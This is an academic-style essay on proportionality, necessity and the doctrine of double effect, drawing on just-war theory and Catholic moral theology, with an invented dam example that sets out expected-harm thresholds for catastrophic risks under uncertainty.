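# Proportionality and the lesser evil when catastrophic risks are uncertain

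## What it means to weigh one evil against another

In ethics and law, proportionality requires that the bad effects of an act not be excessive in relation to its relevant good effects. It matters wherever someone can prevent harm only by harming or endangering somebody else, as when a person fights off an attacker, a commander orders a strike near a village, or a government floods farmland to save a city. Theologians and philosophers developed this reasoning mainly for killing in self-defence and in war. It is much harder to apply when one of the harms being weighed is enormous but may never happen, as with nuclear war or, on some accounts, the development of very advanced AI.

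In *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, McMahan starts from a moral presumption against any act that would harm someone. Such an act needs a justification, and the kind of justification depends a good deal on who suffers the harm.

### The basic terms

A person is liable to a particular harm when, through their own conduct, they have lost the right not to suffer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives the example of a jealous man who is trying to kill another man, who can save himself only by throwing a lethal grenade at the attacker. The attacker has no complaint if the grenade kills him, and his family has no claim to compensation on his behalf. Liability differs from desert. McMahan explains that a wrongdoer whose murder attempt is certain to fail may deserve punishment but is not liable to defensive harm, because hurting him would protect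 nobody. Philosophers disagree about what conduct makes someone liable. McMahan holds that a careful driver who loses control of her car through no fault of her own is liable to defensive harm, since she chose an activity she knew was risky. Others think that only blameworthy people can be liable.

A constraint is a moral rule against treating people in a certain way, even when doing so would have better results. In the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) calls Transplant, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to give his organs to five who are dying.

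Some harms to innocent people seem permissible. A lesser-evil justification is one that permits harming people who are not liable because doing so prevents a substantially greater harm. Most people accept this justification when an engineer diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one workman.

Necessity is the requirement that no less harmful means would achieve the same end. Writers on law often confuse it with proportionality, but an example from McMahan shows the difference. A soldier fighting for an unjust cause is about to launch a weapon that will kill 1,000 people on the other side. They can stop him with either of two equally reliable weapons, one that causes an injury that soon heals and one that leaves him in pain for life. Lifelong pain for one attacker would be proportionate to saving 1,000 lives, but using the second weapon would still be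 wrong because the first would stop him with less harm. Testing for necessity therefore means comparing an act with other ways of reaching the same goal, while testing for proportionality means comparing the good the act does with the harm it does. Comparing means is rarely as simple as in McMahan's example, since the less harmful option is often also less reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war gives the example of diplomacy that would do less harm than fighting but is also less likely to avert the threat. The choice then depends on whether the reduction in expected harm is large enough to make up for the lower chance of success.

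Narrow proportionality limits the harm that may be done to people who are potentially liable to it, while wide proportionality limits the harm that may be done to everyone else. Breaking a man's jaw to stop him from pinching you is disproportionate in the narrow sense. Blowing up a street to stop one burglar is disproportionate in the wide sense, because it harms the neighbours. *Justifying Harm* (Rodin, 2011) treats liability and lesser-evil justifications as two forms of a single proportionality relationship, which draw on the same variables but relate them differently. Wide proportionality matters far more for catastrophic risks, since most of the people at risk have done nothing to lose their rights.

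### Why a net gain is not enough

The phrase "weighing harms" can suggest consequentialism, the view that the right act is whichever has the best results. On the simplest version of this view, any net gain is enough to justify a harm, so killing one person is required if it is the only way to save two and nothing else is at stake.

To justify harm as the lesser evil, McMahan requires that the harm prevented be "substantially greater" than the harm inflicted, because the constraint against harming people is stronger than the constraint against allowing them to suffer equal harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of self-defence explains this margin in terms of rights. If an engineer diverts a train onto a side track to save more lives, he overrides the right to life of the workman there, who never lost that right. An overridden right still has force, which explains why saving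 slightly more lives is not enough and why many people think the victim or his family should be compensated.

The requirement that the lesser evil be substantially less bad changes the verdict in ordinary cases. In *The Limits of Self-Defense* (2016), McMahan considers a person who can repel an attack only by an act that will also kill an innocent bystander. Killing the bystander is disproportionate because that death is not substantially less bad than the victim's. Killing only the attacker would have been permissible, though that also trades one life for one. So the weighing depends on whose deaths they are as well as how many.

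Anyone who insists on this margin will sometimes let more people die than necessary, and consequentialists object to it for that reason. They ask why, if violating a right is so bad, we shouldn't violate one to prevent two violations. Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results, have offered several answers but agree on none. They also disagree about how large a margin "substantially" implies and at what point a constraint gives way.

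Not all writers on proportionality require the good an act does to exceed its harm by a margin. Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), cites Douglas Lackey's view that a war for a just cause is proportionate unless it does "a great deal more harm than good", a standard that tolerates some net loss. The word "proportionate" fits either standard, so anyone who calls an act proportionate should explain how much harm they think a given amount of good can justify.

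### Where the reasoning comes from

The usual starting point is the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense* (*Summa Theologiae* II-II, q. 64, a. 7), he argues that a single act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A man who defends himself intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". The act is still unlawful "if it be out of proportion to the end", and Aquinas gives the example of a man who uses "more than necessary violence". His example of disproportion is a failure of necessity, so the blurring of proportionality and necessity that McMahan complains of goes back at least to Aquinas.

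Catholic writers later built the doctrine of double effect on this passage from Aquinas. The doctrine holds that a harm it would be wrong to intend may be permissible as a foreseen side effect if there is a proportionately serious reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits Aquinas with introducing it and lists proportionality as the last of its four traditional conditions. Some interpreters doubt that he stated it. His example concerns an attacker, and Weiss (2017) argues that Aquinas thought it unlawful to cause the foreseeable death of innocent people, even if the killer does not intend it. If Weiss is right, Aquinas would have rejected the later use of the doctrine to justify civilian deaths as a side effect.

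Just-war theory, the long tradition of argument about when and how states may fight, applies proportionality both to the decision to go to war and to conduct within a war. Hurka's example of the first is the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, which gave NATO a just cause, yet most people think that a military defence of the country would have been horribly wrong because it risked a global nuclear war. Within a war, proportionality allows an army to bomb a vital munitions factory even if a few civilians nearby will unavoidably die, but not to kill thousands of them for a trivial military gain. The theory is not consequentialist in either application. A war with the best possible results can still be wrong if it lacks a just cause, and a proportionate war need not be the best available use of a state's money and soldiers.

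The proportionality rule for conduct in war entered treaty law in 1977 with Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, though the article does not use the word "proportionality". It counts an attack as indiscriminate, and so prohibits it, if the attack "may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life", injury to civilians or damage to civilian objects that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". McMahan objects to weighing these harms against military advantage. He argues that military advantage has no value in itself, and that an army fighting for an unjust end cannot offset civilian deaths by getting closer to that end.

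In the Protocol's rule, the important words for risk are "may be expected" and "anticipated", which mean that an attack is judged by what the commander could foresee beforehand, whatever happened afterwards. Philosophers similarly distinguish fact-relative permissibility, which depends on all the facts, from evidence-relative permissibility, which depends on the evidence the agent has. If every sign indicated that a warehouse was empty but forty people were sheltering inside, a strike on it can be permissible on the evidence and impermissible on the facts. Criminal liability is harder to establish. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to launch an attack "in the knowledge" that it will cause "clearly excessive" harm, so a commander can breach the Protocol's rule by taking a reckless chance without committing that crime.

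For a few possible disasters, states preferred something close to a flat ban over a case-by-case judgement of what would be excessive. Article 56 of the Protocol bars attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even those that are military objectives, if an attack "may cause" the release of dangerous forces and severe civilian losses. The protection lapses only in narrow conditions. A dam, for example, loses it only if an enemy is using the dam outside its normal function and in regular, significant and direct support of military operations, and if an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

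### The dam

An invented case shows what the weighing involves when one of the evils is uncertain. After weeks of rain, a reservoir is close to overflowing an old dam. If the operator opens the gates, the dam will be safe, but the water will pour into a side valley and certainly drown 20 people. If she keeps the gates shut, there is a probability p that the dam bursts and kills 10,000 people in a town downstream. Otherwise it holds and nobody dies. A burst would not reach the side valley. Nobody in either place caused the danger, and there is no time to warn or move anyone.

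Those last stipulations affect whether and how the operator can justify opening the gates. If a telephone call could empty the valley, opening the gates without making it would fail the necessity test, whatever p was. Since nobody is liable, she can appeal only to a lesser-evil justification. The deaths of the 20 would be a side effect, because the town would be just as safe if the valley were empty, so she would not be using them as the surgeon in Transplant uses his patient.

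Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over the possibilities. Here the harms are deaths:

- Gates open: 20 deaths for certain, so 20 expected deaths.
- Gates shut: 10,000 × p, plus 0 × (1 − p), so 10,000p expected deaths.

The two are equal when 10,000p = 20, or p = 0.002. An operator whose only aim is to minimise expected deaths opens the gates whenever the chance of a burst is higher than 1 in 500.

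Now suppose the harm one prevents must be more than ten times the harm one causes. The condition becomes 10,000p > 10 × 20, so p must exceed 2%. Between 0.2% and 2%, the two rules require opposite actions. At 1%, keeping the gates shut leads to 100 expected deaths and opening them leads to 20, but the tenfold rule still requires the operator to keep them shut. In general, with a multiplier k, p must exceed 0.002k. A multiplier of 50 raises the threshold to 10%. At 500, no probability is high enough, so she would have to let the town drown even if the burst were certain.

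The figure of ten is only an illustration, with no special standing in the literature on lesser evils, yet the decision depends on it as much as on the engineering. Adding up expected deaths is also a contested way to compare a certain harm with a possible one. At a chance of failure just above 2%, the dam would have held in about 98 cases out of 100, and in each of those the operator drowns 20 people who would have lived and saves nobody. Killing them may be permissible given her evidence, even though it was pointless given all the facts.

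### Not knowing the odds, and not knowing the stakes

The calculation required a value for p, and sometimes a realistic one is available. If engineers have records of 1,000 dams of the same design under the same load, and 10 of them burst, then 1% is a reasonable figure. The operator does not know whether the dam will burst, but she knows the odds, and her remaining problem is the moral one of how to act on them.

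Suppose instead that the dam is the first of its kind. One engineer puts the chance of a burst at 0.01%, another at 20%, and the evidence favours neither. This is deep uncertainty, where the evidence supports no single probability for the outcomes that matter. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of both thresholds, so the operator cannot settle the question by calculating more carefully. The evidence does not support an average of the two estimates either.

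She might also know exactly what would happen and how likely it was, but still be unsure how bad it would be. This doubt hardly arises when comparing 20 deaths with 10,000, because the harms are of one kind and can be counted, but it does arise with the largest harms. A catastrophic risk is a chance, possibly a very small one, of harm on a vast scale, from thousands of deaths upward. The term covers both the burst dam and a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Extinction would leave nobody to rebuild, whereas other people can rebuild the town after the flood.

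How bad extinction would be depends on a dispute about value that no engineer can resolve. Person-affecting views count only effects on particular people, here those alive now, so they treat extinction as about as bad as some eight billion early deaths. Impersonal views also count the value of lives that may or may not come to exist, which could make the loss larger by many orders of magnitude. If all of humanity were downstream of the dam except the 20 people in the side valley, the break-even probability would be about 1 in 400 million on a person-affecting view, and it may be too small for any engineer to estimate on an impersonal one.

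## Which effects count, and compared with what

The dam operator counted only deaths and compared opening the gates with leaving them shut. Most decisions involve more kinds of effects and more than two options. Before weighing the effects, the decision-maker has to determine which ones count and what course of events to compare them with. Philosophers have debated both questions mostly in connection with war.

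### Goods that cannot justify killing

The simplest view is that every effect counts. James Turner Johnson, a just-war theorist, holds that a war is proportionate if the total good it does outweighs the total evil. Hurka objects that some goods are of the wrong kind. Suppose a country with a just cause for war is also in a recession, and fighting would lift its own economy and the world's, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s. Hurka thinks this benefit could not make an otherwise disproportionate war proportionate, because economic gains cannot justify killing. He also excludes the benefits of speeding up the development of nuclear power or pleasing soldiers who were tired of training.

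Hurka concludes that the only goods that count are those in the war's just causes. A just cause is an aim of the kind that can permit a war, such as resisting aggression or stopping a genocide. He also counts some "contributing" causes, a category he takes from McMahan and Robert McKim. These aims cannot permit a war alone but become legitimate once a country has a sufficient reason to fight. On this view, Israel was wrong to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, because the chance that Iraq would use its weapons aggressively was not enough to justify an attack. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, disarming Iraq became a proper aim of the war that followed and a benefit to weigh against the destruction. Hurka compares this with criminal punishment. A court may not imprison a man because he is likely to commit a crime, but once he has committed one, it may adjust his sentence to prevent others.

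Hurka could find no feature that all the contributing causes share, and called them "just the items on a list". His later essay *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) suggests that how a war produces a benefit also matters. If Saddam Hussein had seized Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait and driven up the price of oil, preventing the damage to the world economy would have counted in favour of fighting him, because that benefit would have come from reversing his conquests. When military spending ends a recession, the benefit comes only from the means of fighting, so it does not count. This distinction fits many people's reactions to the two cases, but Hurka admits that it doesn't work for every good. Citizens' pleasure at a victory, for example, seems irrelevant even when the victory achieves the just cause.

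### Harms, and other people's part in them

Hurka finds almost no matching limit on which harms count. A recession that a war causes counts against it, though a recession that it ends does not count in its favour. Lost scientific research and the pain of the soldiers who fight also count against a war. He describes this asymmetry as a "thumb pressed down on one side" of the scale. The later essay allows at least one exception, for the sadness of an aggressor's citizens at their defeat, which does not count.

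A harder question is whether a harm counts in full when it also depends on someone else's wrongdoing. Hurka imagines a country that defends itself against its eastern neighbour, knowing that its success will encourage its western neighbour to arm and eventually lead to a war further west. That later war is the kind of bad effect that counts towards proportionality, but few people would say that it removes the country's right to defend itself. Yet if other people's wrongdoing always cancelled our responsibility for the resulting harm, NATO could permissibly have fought for Czechoslovakia in 1968 knowing that a nuclear war would follow, since the Soviet Union would have been to blame for it. Hurka finds that conclusion very hard to accept.

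Between these extremes, he considers discounting a harm in only two situations. In the first, the person who suffers the harm made the wrongful choice, as when a civilian volunteers as a human shield at a military target. In the second, someone's choice affects only how much harm our act does, without starting a new chain of events. The second discount would apply to the economic sanctions on Iraq after the Gulf War. Critics said the sanctions killed 500,000 children, while defenders replied that Saddam Hussein could have prevented those deaths. That discount would not apply to a Soviet nuclear attack, which would be a new cause of harm.

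Hurka leaves the matter unresolved, conceding that the sanctions could be "entirely unobjectionable" or "grossly disproportionate" depending on the size of the discount. In *Proportionality and Necessity* he adds that a harm can be wholly one agent's fault and also wholly another's, so blame need not be divided between them. An enemy's blame for a death is therefore not enough to show that the death should weigh less in our own decision.

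### Testing the asymmetry

McMahan once defended a restriction on goods much like Hurka's. He argued that if a benefit is not of a type that can justify war, it makes no sense to give it a role in justifying one. In *Proportionality and Just Cause* (2014), he explains why he gave up that argument. He says one of his main mistakes was to overlook the difference between narrow and wide proportionality.

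The restriction on goods holds for narrow proportionality. An attacker is liable to be harmed only to prevent wrongs for which he is responsible, so no other benefit can help justify harming him on the ground that he is liable. But McMahan calls this point trivial because it follows from what liability means.

McMahan sees no reason to apply the restriction to wide proportionality, and returns to the American economy in the Second World War. If entering the war would have made some Americans poorer, the government would have had to count that as a cost. But if the war effort had also made other Americans far richer, he thinks their gains could have outweighed those losses, even though making people richer is not a just cause for war.

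How large a benefit must be to offset a harm depends on who receives it. McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, suggests that an equal benefit may be enough when it goes to the same people who are harmed. If it goes to others, the benefit must exceed the harm by the margin usually required for a lesser evil.

None of this means that financial gains can help to justify deaths. McMahan still agrees with Hurka that some benefits cannot offset harms at all, or cannot offset certain kinds of harm, and in his examples he weighs economic gains against economic losses. If opening the dam's gates also drove a turbine and earned the operator's company a fortune, the money would not help to justify drowning the 20 people in the valley. It might help to justify ruining a farmer's crops there, particularly if he received some of it.

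Lives saved outside the just cause are harder to dismiss. Suppose a just cause could justify killing at most 1,000 enemy civilians as a side effect, but the war cannot be won without killing 1,100. Winning will also happen to save 2,000 other civilians on the enemy side. The philosopher Frances Kamm, who describes a case of this form, tentatively concludes that the army may fight, provided that the extra 100 deaths are unavoidable in winning and that saving the 2,000 is not its aim. McMahan agrees that the lives saved can make the extra deaths proportionate, but he doubts that it should matter whether the army aims to save them, since intending a good effect seems, if anything, better than merely accepting it.

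McMahan even allows that a war with no just cause could be justified. If people in one country are starving, and a neighbour could feed them only by imposing great hardship (though not starvation) on its own citizens, the neighbour may be entitled to refuse. McMahan thinks it might still be permissible for the starving country to seize the food by force. The war would be unjust in his terms, because the people attacked would have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack, but it might be the lesser evil.

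Hurka's asymmetry therefore seems too broad if it rules out every benefit that is not part of a just cause. A narrower claim is still defensible, namely that a benefit must be serious enough, and of the right kind, to justify the particular harm. This version is also easier to apply outside war. For example, the town's safety can count in favour of opening the gates even though the flood is nobody's wrongdoing.

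### How the two forms of proportionality combine

The two forms of proportionality also set very different limits. Killing someone may be narrowly proportionate if it is the only way to stop him from torturing an innocent person, even though death is a worse harm than the torture. McMahan argues in *Proportionate Defense* that nobody may kill a bystander to prevent the same torture.

An act that is disproportionate in the wide sense is always wrong, because no other justification remains, but one that is disproportionate only in the narrow sense may still be permissible. Suppose a man is partly responsible for a threat and is liable to harm of degree x, but stopping the threat requires harming him to degree x + n. His liability justifies harm up to x. The excess, n, needs a lesser-evil justification, which it may have if the threat is serious enough. McMahan calls this a combined justification.

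A defender might be able to impose the excess harm, n, either on the person who is liable to the rest or on a complete bystander, with the same result. The two people are alike in one respect, since neither is liable to n. Many people would think it worse to choose the bystander, but McMahan says he is uncertain.

Total harm to people who are liable also has a limit, which McMahan calls "proportionality in the aggregate". Narrow proportionality applies to each of them separately, so a war cannot violate it merely by killing too many of them. McMahan thinks the Falkland Islands belong to Britain, but he would call the 1982 war clearly disproportionate if keeping them had required killing 100,000 Argentine soldiers.

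### Other means and other ends

None of these limits concerns whether a gentler method was available. If the people under attack in McMahan's two-weapons case had only the harsher weapon, they could permissibly use it, although its effects would be the same as when they had both.

The difference between necessity and proportionality also matters to the person under threat. McMahan points out in *Proportionate Defense* that if a defence is proportionate but unnecessary, the victim has another way to avoid the harm. If it is necessary but disproportionate, the victim's only permissible choice is to submit.

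Hurka connects necessity and proportionality more closely, treating necessity as a comparative version of proportionality. He subtracts the relevant harms from the relevant benefits for a war and for each alternative, and permits the war only if it has the best balance. This method has the advantage of handling alternatives that achieve somewhat less or carry their own risks. Diplomacy, for instance, may fail and give an aggressor time to arm, making the eventual war bloodier.

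On either account, necessity does not require a state to consider everything else it could do with its resources. McMahan imagines a state that can afford either a humanitarian war that will save 10,000 innocent people or a campaign against a disease that will save 100,000. Fighting the disease is not a way of stopping the killing, so its availability does not make the war unnecessary. The people who die of the disease are not victims of the war, so their deaths don't make it disproportionate. Saving them is an opportunity cost, a good that the state forgoes by spending its resources on the war.

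Opportunity costs may still make the war wrong. McMahan thinks it is arguable, though controversial, that a state willing to spend its resources on one of the two projects must choose the one that saves 90,000 more people. If the claim is true, a war can satisfy proportionality and necessity and still be impermissible. He would not make this a legal rule, because he thinks it would be futile to hold states liable for failing to do even more good elsewhere.

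Whether two options are means to the same end can depend on how we describe the end. When an army could bomb either of two equally useful targets, McMahan treats the choice as a question of necessity, because destroying either one is a means to winning the war. We could likewise describe the humanitarian war and the health campaign as two means of saving innocent lives. The disease counts as an opportunity cost of the war only if we describe the war's end more specifically.

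### Compared with what?

Even a simple statement of an act's effects involves a comparison. In Hurka's example, a war to remove a dictator would kill 10,000 civilians, but the dictator would kill 100,000 if he stayed in power. The relevant effect is that the war saves 90,000 lives on balance, which is true only relative to the baseline, a future in which nobody removes him.

Mellow argues in *Counterfactuals and the Proportionality Criterion* (2006) that one must compare a war with what would happen without it. The situation before the crisis is the wrong baseline because it may no longer be available. He cites Hurka's remark that the relevant number of American lives for the war in Afghanistan does not include the civilians killed on September 11, since "their lives were already lost". But a government that does not go to war will do something else, and philosophers disagree about which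 alternative to use in the comparison.

Gregory Kavka, writing about the Gulf War, proposed comparing a war with whatever the state would most likely do if it did not fight. McMahan thinks this faces a decisive objection, since a state that would otherwise carry out a genocide could call any less deadly war proportionate. Mellow concludes that the baseline needs a moral qualification, and one way to supply it is to consider only what the state would do among its permissible options. Hurka shows that this is still unsatisfactory with an example of two countries considering identical wars. If they do not fight, one will spend the money on its poor and the other on tax breaks for the rich. The first country's war would be compared with a better alternative, so that country would have less right to fight because it behaves better in peacetime.

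Using the best permissible alternative would treat both countries equally. McMahan objects that this would turn proportionality into a requirement to do the most good possible, which would bring opportunity costs back in. In 2008, Hurka instead compared war with the least beneficial alternative that morality permits. McMahan replies with the example of a state whose least beneficial permissible alternative is to collect debts from poor countries. If going to war would keep it from collecting them, the relief to those countries would help offset the deaths of bystanders, which seems arbitrary.

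The dam shows how much can depend on this choice. Suppose the chance of a burst is 2.1%, so leaving the gates shut means 210 expected deaths. Suppose also that the operator must stay at the controls until morning if she opens the gates. If she leaves them shut, she will take her boat and save 12 people from a flooded farm. Nobody else can reach them, and the rescue is so dangerous that she would be entitled to go home instead. As before, the good must be more than ten times the harm. Opening the gates drowns 20 people, so it must prevent more than 200 expected deaths.

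- Compared with going home, her worst permissible alternative, opening the gates prevents 210 expected deaths and is proportionate.
- Compared with the rescue, which is both her best permissible alternative and what she would actually do, opening the gates prevents 210 but loses 12. The balance is 198, so it is disproportionate.

The river, the dam and everyone's prospects are the same in both comparisons.

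In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan himself compared a defensive act with doing nothing to prevent the threatened harm. He counted the harms the act causes and prevents, and ignored whatever else the agent might have done with her time. On this view, the deaths of the 12 people at the farm are not counted. They may still be a reason to leave the gates shut, but they don't make opening the gates disproportionate.

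This is probably the most natural baseline, but it gives odd results when someone else would cause the same harm. In another of Kamm's cases, a country defending itself kills some of the aggressor's soldiers, who would otherwise have died soon afterwards in an attack by a third country. McMahan inferred in 2014 that because being killed by the defender is no worse for these soldiers than what would have happened anyway, the defender does not harm them in the sense that matters for proportionality. Applied generally, that reasoning would let a killer exclude from the calculation any victim whom someone else was about to kill. People who say that someone else will build a dangerous technology anyway rely on a similar comparison.

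McMahan later retreated from his earlier position after unpublished work by Ben Bronner, on cases where one cause duplicates or forestalls another, persuaded him that there is unlikely to be any general formula for choosing the baseline. On Bronner's account, we can always identify the harm an act prevents by some comparison with what would otherwise have happened, but "different counterfactuals are relevant in different cases". The choice of baseline is then a matter of judgement, so two people who agree about every consequence of an act may still disagree about whether it is proportionate.

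"Doing nothing" can be ambiguous at the dam. Suppose the chance of a burst is 1%, and an automatic system will open the gates at midnight unless the operator switches it off. If doing nothing means not touching the controls, the baseline is open gates and 20 deaths. Switching the system off would then save 20 people but add 100 expected deaths in the town, which is plainly disproportionate, so she must let the gates open. If the baseline is instead the dam's current state, with the gates shut, letting them open would kill 20 people to prevent 100 expected deaths. That falls short of the tenfold margin, so she must switch the system off.

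## Double effect and harm that is foreseen but not intended

Two people who agree on the baseline and on every effect of an act can still disagree about whether it is permissible, because one of them thinks it matters which effects the agent intended. The best-known account of how intention might matter is the doctrine of double effect, which is more lenient towards foreseen side effects than towards intended harms.

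### The two bombers

Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), gives four conditions. A person may do something that they foresee will have both a good and a bad effect if:

1. the act in itself is good or at least morally neutral;
2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means of producing the good one;
4. there is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

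The usual illustration, also used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber destroys a military target, such as a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill nearby civilians. Suppose both have a just cause, the same number of civilians will certainly die in each raid, and each raid will shorten the war by a month. Many people think only the tactical bomber may go ahead.

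Both pilots seem to meet the requirement that the act itself be neutral, since each merely presses a button to release his bombs. Roughley, in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’* (2007), points out that almost any act is neutral when described in so little detail, so the requirement would exclude almost nothing. He suggests describing the act as the agent intends it. Under that description, the tactical bomber destroys a factory, which is permissible in a just war, while the terror bomber kills civilians, which is not.

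To intend something here is to choose it as an end or as a means to an end. If every civilian happened to be away on the night of the raid, the tactical bomber would still achieve his aim, but the terror bomber's plan would fail. Even if the terror bomber regrets the deaths and wishes he could end the war some other way, he intends them as a means, so he also breaks the rule against producing the good effect through the bad one.

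Roughley thinks this rule about means is redundant. If a "means" is whatever the agent regards as one, the ban on intending the bad effect already covers it. If a "means" is whatever actually causes the good effect, the results are absurd. Suppose the enemy surrenders out of grief for children who died near the factory, not because the factory is gone. The tactical bomber's raid would then be wrong because the deaths happened to end the war, though it would have been permissible if it had achieved nothing. Kockler (2007), in *The Principle of Double Effect and Proportionate Reason*, reports that some theologians go further and treat the first three conditions as three ways of saying that the act must not be intrinsically evil.

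The tactical bomber still needs a proportionate reason. A doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine may not intend the patient's death either, but relieving that pain could not justify it. In the Catholic tradition, a proportionate reason cannot justify what the terror bomber does, because the ban on intending the death of innocent people is absolute.

Real raids are harder to classify because planners can want both to destroy factories and to frighten the people who work in them, and the same bombs may do both. *Double Think and Double Effect*, an article in the journal *Blackfriars*, discusses the bombing of Hamburg in July 1943, when incendiaries burned the centre of the city. A defender of the raid could point to the damage to the German war effort and the casualties avoided by a shorter war.

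In 1977, Michael Walzer argued that people who cause harm as a side effect, even for a good reason, must also accept some extra risk or give up some of the benefit to reduce that harm. The tactical bomber might have to fly lower, where he can aim more accurately but enemy gunners can reach him. Without this requirement, he could accept the civilians' deaths and do nothing to prevent the avoidable ones. How much danger he must accept is also a question of proportion, between his own safety and theirs.

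### Using people

The doctrine depends on exactly what an agent intends, and agents can describe their intentions very narrowly. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett observed that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. His plan would still work if they all came back to life afterwards, so perhaps he doesn't intend their deaths either.

Some defenders of the doctrine accept narrow descriptions of what a person intends. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, considers a bystander who pushes a heavy man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. She argues that the bystander intends to block the trolley with the man's body but does not intend to kill him. She still condemns the push because it is unfair to force the man to block the trolley. Her account gives the right verdict,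 but it relies on fairness where many people expected the doctrine to rely on intention.

Warren Quinn's 1989 restatement of the doctrine avoids this difficulty. He calls harmful agency direct when the victims are harmed at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something to further a purpose through their involvement. It is indirect when the agent either has no use for the victims or uses them in a way that does not contribute to their harm. The terror bomber is a direct agent however he describes his aim, and so is the person who pushes the man off the bridge. The tactical bomber is an indirect agent, because he would be just as successful if nobody lived near the factory.

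Quinn drew the distinction because he thought direct agency treats the victims as material for someone else's plans. He argued that people have a claim against being harmed and a further claim against being made to serve purposes they do not share. The terror bomber's victims can complain of both the harm and being used, while the civilians near the factory can complain only of the harm. Quinn held that direct harm can still be justified, but that it needs a larger benefit to offset it than the same harm caused indirectly.

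The dam example could put numbers on this. Suppose the operator's gates are too small to save the dam, but officials upstream would divert the river if they heard that 20 people had drowned in the side valley. If she floods the valley to make them act, she uses the 20 much as the terror bomber uses civilians. Suppose also that the good must be ten times the harm when the harm is a side effect, and a hundred times when it comes from using people. The chance of a burst would then have to exceed 2% in the original case and 20% in this one. These multipliers are invented. An absolutist would reject the second plan even if the dam were certain to burst.

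### What makes a reason proportionate

Theologians have identified many factors that affect how serious a reason must be to justify allowing a bad effect, but they have not agreed on how to measure that seriousness. Mangan mainly credits the Salmanticenses, a group of theologians at Salamanca, and a treatise one of them wrote in 1647 with turning double effect into a general principle. They required a stronger reason when the evil was greater, more closely connected to its cause or more certain to follow, and when there would be fewer ways to prevent it after the act. The kind of evil also mattered, so a need that would excuse causing scandal might be too slight to excuse causing a death. Jean-Pierre Gury, whose textbook of 1850 gave the principle its modern form, added that the reason must be stronger the less right the agent has to do the act. Cataldo (2022), in *The Principle of the Double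 Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness*, finds a similar list in later Catholic manuals, including how strongly the agent is obliged to prevent the bad effect.

These lists do not require the good effect to be larger than the bad one. In Kockler's wording, the bad effect must not outweigh the good, so an even exchange would pass. Aquinas accepted such an exchange in self-defence, because he thought a person has a stronger duty to protect his own life than someone else's. A standard that allows an even exchange is less demanding than McMahan's requirement that a lesser evil prevent substantially greater harm, though Aquinas was discussing attackers and McMahan's concerns harm to people who are not liable.

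Alison McIntyre and other critics regard the proportionality condition as too vague to decide anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that the specific principles that make a harm permissible, once stated, provide all of the justification. In palliative care, for example, much depends on whether the patient or the patient's representative has agreed to the treatment, and consent is not naturally a matter of weighing harms against benefits. The law of war also obliges attackers to warn civilians unless circumstances prevent it, a duty that nobody could derive from the four conditions. The criticism seems right about any attempt to use the conditions as a complete test, but they can still identify which acts need a proportionate reason, while other principles determine what counts as one.

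### Proportionalism and its rejection

Some Catholic theologians concluded that proportionate reason was the core of the doctrine. Cavanaugh (1995) traces this movement, proportionalism, to an article by Peter Knauer published in French in 1965 and later revised in German and English. In the English version, *The Hermeneutic Function of the Principle of Double Effect*, Knauer (1967) argued that an evil counts as directly intended, in the sense that makes an act wrong, only if the agent lacks a "commensurate reason" for causing it. The quality of the reason therefore determines what the agent counts as intending, so intention no longer settles whether the reason is good enough.

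Richard McCormick, an American Jesuit, set three conditions for such a reason. The value at stake must be at least equal to the one sacrificed, there must be no less harmful way to protect it, and protecting it in this way must not undermine it in the long run. Proportionalists call harms such as death and pain "premoral" evils, meaning that they are bad but causing them is not automatically morally wrong. On this view, the terror bomber's use of death as a means does not by itself make his act wrong. A proportionalist can still argue that killing civilians to save lives weakens the protection of life everywhere, but that is partly a prediction and could be mistaken.

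In *Veritatis Splendor*, an encyclical on moral theology, John Paul II (1993) rejected both proportionalism and consequentialism. He argued that "an exhaustive rational calculation" of an act's good and bad consequences "is not possible", and that debatable calculations cannot ground an absolute obligation. His more basic objection was that some kinds of act, such as genocide, slavery and torture, are always wrong because of what the agent chooses to do, regardless of any further purpose. Finnis (2015), in an essay also titled *Veritatis Splendor*, takes these exceptionless norms to be the encyclical's central teaching.

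The Pope allowed some comparison of evils. He repeated Paul VI's teaching that it is sometimes lawful to tolerate a lesser moral evil to avoid a greater one, but never to do evil so that good may come of it. According to Kockler, some theologians complain that the Pope misrepresented proportionalists as people who think a good end can justify any means. They say that they examine the means as well as the end, and that they set out only to develop the fourth condition. This may describe their aims fairly, but it does not answer the Pope's basic objection, because examining the means case by case cannot by itself show that torture is always wrong.

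His argument about calculation also counts against the traditional double effect he defends, because the tactical bomber has to compare good effects with bad ones too. If that comparison is impossible, the bomber can't tell whether he has a proportionate reason, and traditional double effect becomes as unusable as proportionalism. Someone who accepts the argument needs a different account of what the fourth condition requires.

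### Whether goods share a scale

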